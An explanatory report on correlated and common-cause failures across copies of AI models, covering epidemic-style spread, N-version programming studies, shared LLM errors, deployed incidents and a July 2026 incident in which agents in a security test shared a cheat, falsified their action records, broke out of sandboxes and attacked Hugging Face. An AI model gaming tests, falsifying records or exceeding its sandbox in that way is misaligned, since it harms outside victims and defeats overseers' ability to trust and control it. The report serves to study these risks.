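Repairing or isolating affected copies quickly enough can stop the spread completely. The fault dies out if each affected copy infects, on average, fewer than one other copy before someone repairs or isolates it. If the average is above one, the fault can spread through the fleet. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases.

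For example, suppose each affected copy sends five messages to randomly chosen copies before it is repaired, and repaired copies stay repaired. If fewer than one in five recipients catch the fault, it dies out. If one in four do, a fault that spreads past the first few copies reaches about 37% of the fleet. If four in five do, it reaches about 98%. The inputs are made up, and the percentages come from the standard epidemic calculation.

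Identical weights probably raise the share of recipients that succumb, because a message that fools one copy is likely to fool others in a similar situation, just as most of the Mythos 5 replays repeated the original attack. The share should be lower if the recipients have different tasks and instructions. A company can also limit the spread by reducing the number of messages each copy sends, whatever the messages contain.

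A second kind of spread depends on what most other copies are doing. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of agents running on the same model had to agree on one of two names. Once a group had agreed, it kept using that name indefinitely. The researchers then added agents that always used the other name. The group settled into a mixture of the two names when the share of added agents was below a certain threshold, and all the agents switched to the other name when it was above.

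This share, the tipping point, ranged from 2% for one version of Llama 3 to 67% for a version of Llama 2. It also depended on which name the group had started with. Models had a built-in bias towards one of the names, and it took more committed agents to overturn a convention that matched this bias. In groups running on a version of Llama 3.1, the bias was so strong that they abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

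If the same percentages held in a fleet of 10,000 copies, 200 copies would be enough to change the fleet's behaviour for the most easily swayed model, while the most resistant model would need 6,700. A developer who measured the tipping point for one model would learn little about its successor. Because the models' own leanings have a strong effect, some of the influence that seems to come from contact between copies can come from their shared weights.

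Agreeing on a name is much less serious than joining in harmful behaviour. The goal of the exercise was to agree, and neither name was worse than the other. Copies that are fixing software or answering customers have less reason to imitate each other, and safety training may make them resist a harmful convention. The experiment is better evidence that groups of copies have tipping points than of where those points lie for behaviour that matters.

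In AISI's July 2026 tests, copies of a model came into unplanned contact. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The agent had deliberately published its own account's login details, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

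The agents ran separately, and AISI had isolated them from its other internal systems, but they could all reach the public internet. Preventing copies from communicating therefore requires blocking every outside place where one copy could leave a message for another.

It isn't clear how much the contact between the agents mattered. The later agents obtained resources from an earlier one, but they may already have been inclined to go beyond the test. iTnews also reported that four Mythos 5 runs independently made their locally hosted attack tools reachable from the internet, which an investigator could easily have mistaken for a cascade.

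## Experiments: whether different models fail on different inputs

A company could guard against all its copies failing together by running several different models instead of copies of one. A trigger that disables one model might leave the others working. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same inputs. Engineers began testing that with ordinary software decades before anyone could test it with language models.

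### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. Every program processes each input, and the system uses the majority output. As with backup pumps in a nuclear plant, the full gain in reliability requires failures to be independent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the full results of a 1984 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 processed the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its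 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The pairwise correlation behind this result was small, roughly 0.018. The published counts imply that when one program failed, any other given program failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.07% on a random input.

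The students had made similar mistakes without any contact, perhaps because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed. About half of all the faults were shared by two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities.

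Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, roughly 35 times less often than it did.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked casually, that its 200 tests were inadequate and that its program was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, which had stricter rules, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults among them.

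In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same inputs. Many of the coincident failures in their data came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA group hadn't published the failure data needed to test independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

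Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger argument about independence. The criticism that their programs were too small was weaker than it sounded, since UCLA's Pascal program was only about 1,300 lines long and theirs averaged 554. But they agreed that their result applied to one small problem. They argued that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, not that it was useless.

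### The same job for AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

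That ratio is lower than for the students' programs, but the programs that failed were much more alike. Only 21 programs failed, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

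A majority vote of three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with about 18-fold for the students' programs. Much of that threefold improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173.

Each combination produced only one program, so the experiment doesn't compare different models with copies of the same model. It also used only one specification. Still, the programs had the same mistake even though they were written in different languages with different companies' tools.

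### Measuring shared mistakes

Most of the evidence on language models comes from questions with known answers. Counting how often two models agree would be a misleading way to measure whether they fail on the same questions, because most of the agreement between two good models comes from both being right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that tests 71 models on four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

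This measure ignores how often the models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Models that fail on different questions therefore score close to zero. The researchers also ask each model every question five times, because its answer may change between runs.

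Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for accuracy by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.20. Two models that are right only half the time would agree on 33% by chance, so 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities each model assigns to all the options, so two nearly undecided models don't count as completely disagreeing just because they lean toward different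 answers.

### Capability and shared developers

Both 2025 studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was about 74% for two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer raised the rate by only 2 percentage points.

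The order was different on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added almost 7, and a shared architecture added almost 8. Some similarities had no obvious explanation. For example, on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the two models had no publicly stated connection.

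The questions may explain part of the trend with capability. Better models make fewer mistakes, and those may be concentrated on questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally tempting.

Two studies from 2026 measure the ordinary correlation between one leading model's errors and another's. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers on general-knowledge, science and maths questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge which of two answers was better.

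| Source | Test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | One harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging pairs of answers | 0.40 (Gemini models only) | 0.42 |

Buying leading models from different companies therefore seems to add little diversity. The study's six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so by the earlier formula for correlated copies, they carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. A leading model and one with openly available weights had a correlation of only 0.07. The study doesn't identify the cause, but the result suggests that a company may have to include weaker models to get diversity.

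Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But this also affects human forecasters, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

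Pairwise figures can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave competition-style maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them. No system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to every pair of AI models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail at once, just as r alone couldn't for copies of one model. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

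### From mistakes to misbehaviour

Giving a wrong answer on a maths test is very different from attacking a real company, and the little evidence on misbehaviour suggests larger differences between models. In the replays described earlier, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did from the same point. A company running all four would have had far fewer attacks than one running only Mythos 5, but more than one running only the safest model.

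A planted trigger phrase should also affect only the models whose training data contained it. But developers train on much of the same public text, so one set of tampered web pages could affect several models.

Developers may also rely on similar safety methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that common alignment techniques would fail under mostly the same conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed at the same time.

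### When a mixture is safer

Even if models do fail on different inputs, mixing them can raise the risk as well as lower it. Alignment researchers have a simple formula for this, for a developer that deploys many models, any of which might be deceptive in the sense discussed earlier:

risk = p·c·(1−ε)^η + (1−p)·c·ε^η

Here p is the probability that the models' shared training tends to produce deceptive models, and ε is the probability that any given model turns out the opposite way from that tendency. With copies of one model, ε is 0. If a share x of the models is deceptive, the probability of a catastrophe is c·x^η, where c is the probability of a catastrophe if every model is deceptive and η sets how quickly this probability grows with x.

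This is a version of the hidden shared state described earlier. If the common training is bad, a share 1−ε of the models is deceptive, and if it is good, a share ε is. The formula adds up the danger in the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it gives these risks:

| How danger grows | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share (η = 1) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
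| With its square (η = 2) | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| With its fifth power (η = 5) | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Take η = 2 and ε = 0.1. If the common training is bad, 90% of the models are deceptive instead of all of them, and the danger falls from 0.5 to 0.405. If the training is good, 10% are deceptive instead of none, and the danger rises from 0 to 0.005. Good training is nine times as likely, but the reduction in the bad case is 19 times as large as the increase in the good case, so the total risk falls slightly. At ε = 0.2 the two effects cancel.

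When danger grows in proportion to the share, the reduction and the increase are both 0.05. The increase happens nine times as often, so mixing the models nearly doubles the risk. For η = 1, diversity helps only if bad training is more likely than not.

The formula slightly understates the benefit of diversity, because ε also changes the average share of models that are deceptive, raising it from 10% to 18% at ε = 0.1. If the developer could instead make the models less correlated while each still had a 10% chance of being deceptive, the risk would stay at 0.05 for η = 1. For η = 2 and a large number of models, the risk would be c[p² + r·p(1−p)], which is 0.05 when the correlation r is 1, 0.023 when r is 0.4 and 0.005 when r is 0. If danger grew more slowly than the share of deceptive models, reducing the correlation would still raise the risk. Diversity therefore still lowers the risk only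 if danger grows faster than that share.

Using several models instead of one can raise or lower the risk, depending on the harm. If any one model can leak a customer database, a single deceptive model is enough to do all the damage, so each added model is another chance of a leak. If people can cope with losing a fifth of their assistants but not all of them, spreading the work over several models is much safer.

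When harm has a threshold, the exact number of models can matter a great deal. In the earlier bank example, 2,000 failures among 10,000 assistants bring down the bank. Suppose the bank's customers use several models in equal numbers, and in each correction window each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes all its copies fail:

| Models | Copies of each | Correlation between models | Chance that the bank collapses |
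|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 1,667 | 0 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 6 | 1,667 | 0.02 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1,667 | 0.4 | 1 in 520 |

With five models, the failure of any one can make the bank collapse, so a collapse is five times as likely as with one model. With six, at least two have to fail together, which is very rare if their failures are independent. The last two rows assume a common cause that is either present or absent. A correlation of 0.02, about what Knight and Leveson found, removes most of the benefit of using six models. At 0.4, the level for leading models' ordinary mistakes, a collapse is nearly twice as likely with six models as with one. The correlation for serious failures may be quite different from both figures.

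Mixing models also has disadvantages when none of them is failing. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank job applicants. Employers that all used the newest models hired better applicants than employers that chose models at random, even though the newest models' errors were more alike. A company that uses six models also has to test and repair all six, and it has fewer records of how each one fails.

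Using different programs protects a system more easily when it can stop safely, because only one of two programs has to be right. A majority vote of three needs at least two to be right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land the plane. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. A company could similarly have two models check each bank transfer and hold any they disagree on, which would protect the bank unless the same false story fooled both models. For work that can't wait, such as responding to a cyberattack, stopping may be as harmful as a mistake.

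## Deployed systems: faulty updates that reached every copy

The 72-hour correction window in the earlier calculation of k = N × a × L was invented, but several companies have published the times of their own failures, which give real windows to compare it with. Each case below is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because a company changed an instruction, a model or a piece of software that many copies shared, and the change made the copies worse.

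### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some of them presumably used other models.

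OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Correcting the update therefore took about five days, three of which passed before the company acted.

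In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

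The rollback could not change replies that people had already read. As a rough illustration, if each weekly user sent ten messages a week, ChatGPT would have written about 3.6 billion replies in five days. If one in a million had a serious effect on someone's life, that would be 3,600 people. Both rates are made up, and OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many users acted on bad advice.

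### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed code behind the bot and accidentally reinstated a set of discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said the change led Grok to draw on other users' posts even when they contained extremist views, as reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories.

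The code was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the bot's public replies on July 8, although people could still talk to Grok privately. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt. By that evening it was also deleting the posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported, but many people had already seen them. Because the change applied to the bot's replies across X, it affected people who read those replies as well as people who had asked Grok a question.

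The window may have been longer than sixteen hours. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. In a July 12 post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk said that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" had gone into the underlying model. If he was right, removing the old instructions stopped the worst behaviour but left a flaw in the weights that only a newly trained model would fix.

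### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults that summer were in the software that runs its Claude models, and they affected only part of the traffic. The first began on August 5, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. On August 29 a routine change to how the system divides work between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% for one hour on August 31. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also reports that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Someone whose first request was misrouted was likely to have the next one misrouted too.

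Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting made some servers occasionally produce words that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. Another change exposed an old bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The bug was in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

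Users started complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. It reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2. On September 4, it began reversing the other late-August change and released a fix for the misdirected requests. That fix reached the last cloud platform on September 18. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed mitigations for all three faults by September 12, more than five weeks after the first began. Users had meanwhile lost time to bad answers and broken code.

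Claude runs on three kinds of chip, which limited the damage. The two late-August faults didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. But the variety of chips also made the problem harder to diagnose, because users on different platforms saw different symptoms at different rates. A fault that affected every answer would probably have been obvious within days.

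The fault affected only a small share of requests, which offset much of the effect of the slow fix. Even if 16% of Sonnet 4 requests had been misrouted in every hour from August 29 until the fix fully reached Anthropic's own platform on September 16, the total misrouted since August 5 would equal about three days of the model's traffic there. The true total must have been much smaller, because 16% was the share in the worst hour. The GPT-4o fault was much shorter, but the faulty version handled nearly all of that model's traffic for several days.

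### Claude Code and ChatGPT in 2026

Claude Code got worse again the following spring, this time because of three changes to the tool itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates:

- On March 4 the company reduced how long the model thinks by default, because long delays made the program seem frozen. Users said it had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. This was a deliberate trade-off and not a bug.
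- On March 26 it began deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude carried on working while forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16 it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

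Anthropic did not say how many users were affected. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because employees used different builds of the program from the public and partly because the tests were too narrow. Stella Laurenzo provided some of the most detailed evidence, analysing 6,852 session files and finding that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic did not confirm all her claims in its account. On April 23 the company reset every subscriber's usage limit, which partly made up for the usage wasted by the deletion bug but not for the hours users had spent correcting Claude's work.

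ChatGPT's outages that year were much shorter. On July 25, an incompatible configuration change broke an internal login service, and some users of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products got errors for about 51 minutes until engineers reversed the change. About an hour and a half later, an automated system applied the same configuration again, causing another 34 minutes of errors. OpenAI (2026) traced the repeat to a bug that had disabled the engineers' block on the configuration. Another configuration change, on June 2, disrupted several services for about two and a quarter hours, according to OpenAI (2026). Both incidents interrupted service without changing the model's behaviour.

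### CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024

The largest of these failures involved CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, rather than a language model. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made computers crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Because many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services, the outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

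The failure happened because part of the software was designed to take 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm until a file required the 21st. The program then read past the end of its list, and because it runs deep in Windows, the whole computer crashed.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike acknowledged in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that many machines that had received it crashed each time they started and couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected version. Someone had to apply a workaround to each of these computers unless the organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

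If a technician takes 15 minutes to repair one computer, 8.5 million repairs take about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and automation must have saved a lot of labour. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were online by the evening of July 24, compared with before the update, and about 99% by July 29. Each failure was recoverable, so a reviewer who saw only one crash and its repair would have judged the stakes to be low, but the organisations affected had too few technicians to repair all their computers quickly.

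### How long detection and correction took

| Fault | Reach | Time to notice | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Nearly all GPT-4o use in ChatGPT | 3 days | 3 days for a new prompt, 5 for the rollback |
| Grok's old instructions | Its public replies on X | Under 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Misdirected Claude requests | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 3 to 4 weeks | 30 days, or 44 on the last platform |
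| Stray characters from Claude | Some requests to three models | Under 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | Sessions idle for over an hour | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limits | Claude Code with three models | Under 4 days | 4 days |
| ChatGPT outage of July 25 | Some users | Under 51 minutes | 51 minutes, then 34 for the repeat |
| CrowdStrike's file | 8.5 million computers | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 11 days to repair 99% |

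The hypothetical 72 hours is reasonable, and perhaps optimistic, for a fault that changes a model's behaviour, since most of the AI behaviour faults in the table lasted longer. Users notice an outage from its error messages, but a slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and each user sees only a few of them.

The list is probably biased towards short windows. Companies tend to publish an account of a fault after many users have complained, so the list is missing faults that nobody noticed.

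All the companies first corrected the behaviour by going back to an earlier version, removing the bad change or adding a patch. In Christiano's argument, the developer retrains the model on its failures, but none of these companies waited to do that. Their quicker fixes don't train the model to avoid the fault, so it can return if its cause remains, as happened when OpenAI's automated system reapplied the bad configuration.

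Rollback works less well when the fault has been in training for a long time. From late 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers containing such words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use it.

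OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It had no clean version of that model to return to, so it added an instruction to suppress the habit. The goblin habit was harmless, but a dangerous habit with the same history would be much harder to remove than the April flattery, because several generations of models would share it.

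### Where staged release helped and where it failed

In a staged release, a company first sends a change to a small group of users, often called a canary group, and extends it to more users only if nothing goes wrong. This reduces N, because a fault that somebody recognises in the first group never reaches the other copies.

CrowdStrike would have benefited most from staged release. It already released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent its frequent attack-description files to everyone at once, so even customers who had chosen an older version received the faulty file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would probably have crashed, and crashes are easy to notice. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the staged release it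 has since introduced for these files, with a waiting period at each stage.

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who liked it. The test measured approval, and the fault was a tendency to seek approval, so testing more users would only have made the company more confident. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the measurements are favourable.

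Anthropic used canary groups in 2025, but its evaluations were too noisy to detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A modest test is also unlikely to detect a small decline. If a change lowers the share of tasks that a model completes from 50% to 47%, a company would need to run about 4,400 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and more gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

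A routine server adjustment made the misdirected requests much more common, and nobody at Anthropic connected it with the sudden increase in complaints on August 29. Releasing only new models in stages leaves out changes to instructions, settings and servers, which caused most of the faults here.

Which servers get an update first also matters. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI started a routine deployment with the groups of servers that were handling most of ChatGPT's traffic, and a missing configuration made them reject requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point. Engineers paused the deployment before it reached other servers, and the service recovered within 20 minutes.

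### Faults that ordinary use reveals

The AI faults in these cases showed up in ordinary use. People got flattering answers without saying anything unusual, and the Claude Code bug appeared after they left a session for just an hour. Users therefore encountered the faults within days, although the companies sometimes took weeks to believe their reports. The times in the table apply to faults of this kind and are little evidence of how long a flaw could stay hidden if only a rare event triggers it.

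CrowdStrike's mismatch comes closest to a rare trigger. It had been in customers' software since February 28, 2024, 142 days before the crash, and went undetected through the company's release tests, a stress test and four earlier files that used the same feature. The 12 automated test cases and all the earlier files accepted any value in the 21st field, so none of them caused the program to read that field, and more tests or files of the same kind would not have exposed the mismatch. The first file that required a specific value there crashed the machines that loaded it.

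A staged release would have caught this mismatch because the trigger was in the file itself, and a small group would have received it first. If the trigger is a date or a news event, a faulty model can pass every stage in the weeks before, and then all its copies can fail on the same day.

CrowdStrike's engineers also had two advantages that an AI developer might lack. They could read the code, find the miscount and add a check that rejects any file with the same error, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. They could also withdraw the trigger, because the company had sent it out itself. An AI model's failure might be triggered by something its developer doesn't control, such as a date or a news event.

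## Incident report: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

The best-documented case of many AI agents misbehaving together began in a security test at OpenAI. Between July 10 and July 13, 2026, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and shared more than 70,000 messages and files.

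On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The message boards before July

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software,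 and agents had been using it to leave each other messages for weeks:

- **May 12:** An agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.
- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online against the rules.
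- **June 26:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to that run. They found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **July 4 to 6:** Heavy traffic from the agents made the store crash. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaw that had given the agents control, and started a fresh version with no messages in it.
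- **July 7:** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. The repairs addressed the break-in but did not change the models.

### From a shared cheat to an attack

Agents had a new message board by the late afternoon of July 8, less than a day after the first agents in the investigators' records started work. That night another agent, apparently unaware of the first board, started a second one by asking for help with a task it had judged impossible. The second board became the main one.

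Within an hour, an agent posted a cheat that gave the flag for any task without solving it. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. These figures count the agents that wrote messages, so they don't measure exactly how fast the cheat spread. Later, on the afternoon of July 9, an agent shared a tool that let agents falsify part of the record of their own actions. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified records this way.

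As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the cheat would have been enough to pass the test. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that their records would go through a second check, which would fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the test scored them.

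On July 10, an agent found login details that 14 Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private data, and a second agent repeated this and posted the result. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been involved in the attack, but by the afternoon more than 90% were.

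At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and other agents then did the same. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the runs. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

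### Discovery and containment

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. By then, agents were taking control of internal servers, some using material that earlier agents had left in the store. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved on another service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, blocked all ExploitGym runs, and announced its role the next day.

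By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the work that used the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

### How many agents joined

The share of agents that failed together depends heavily on which agents are counted:

| Group | Size | Took part in the attack |
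|---|---|---|
| All agents launched in the restarted tests | Tens of thousands | About 700, so at most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the main board | About 1,200 | About 700, or 58% |
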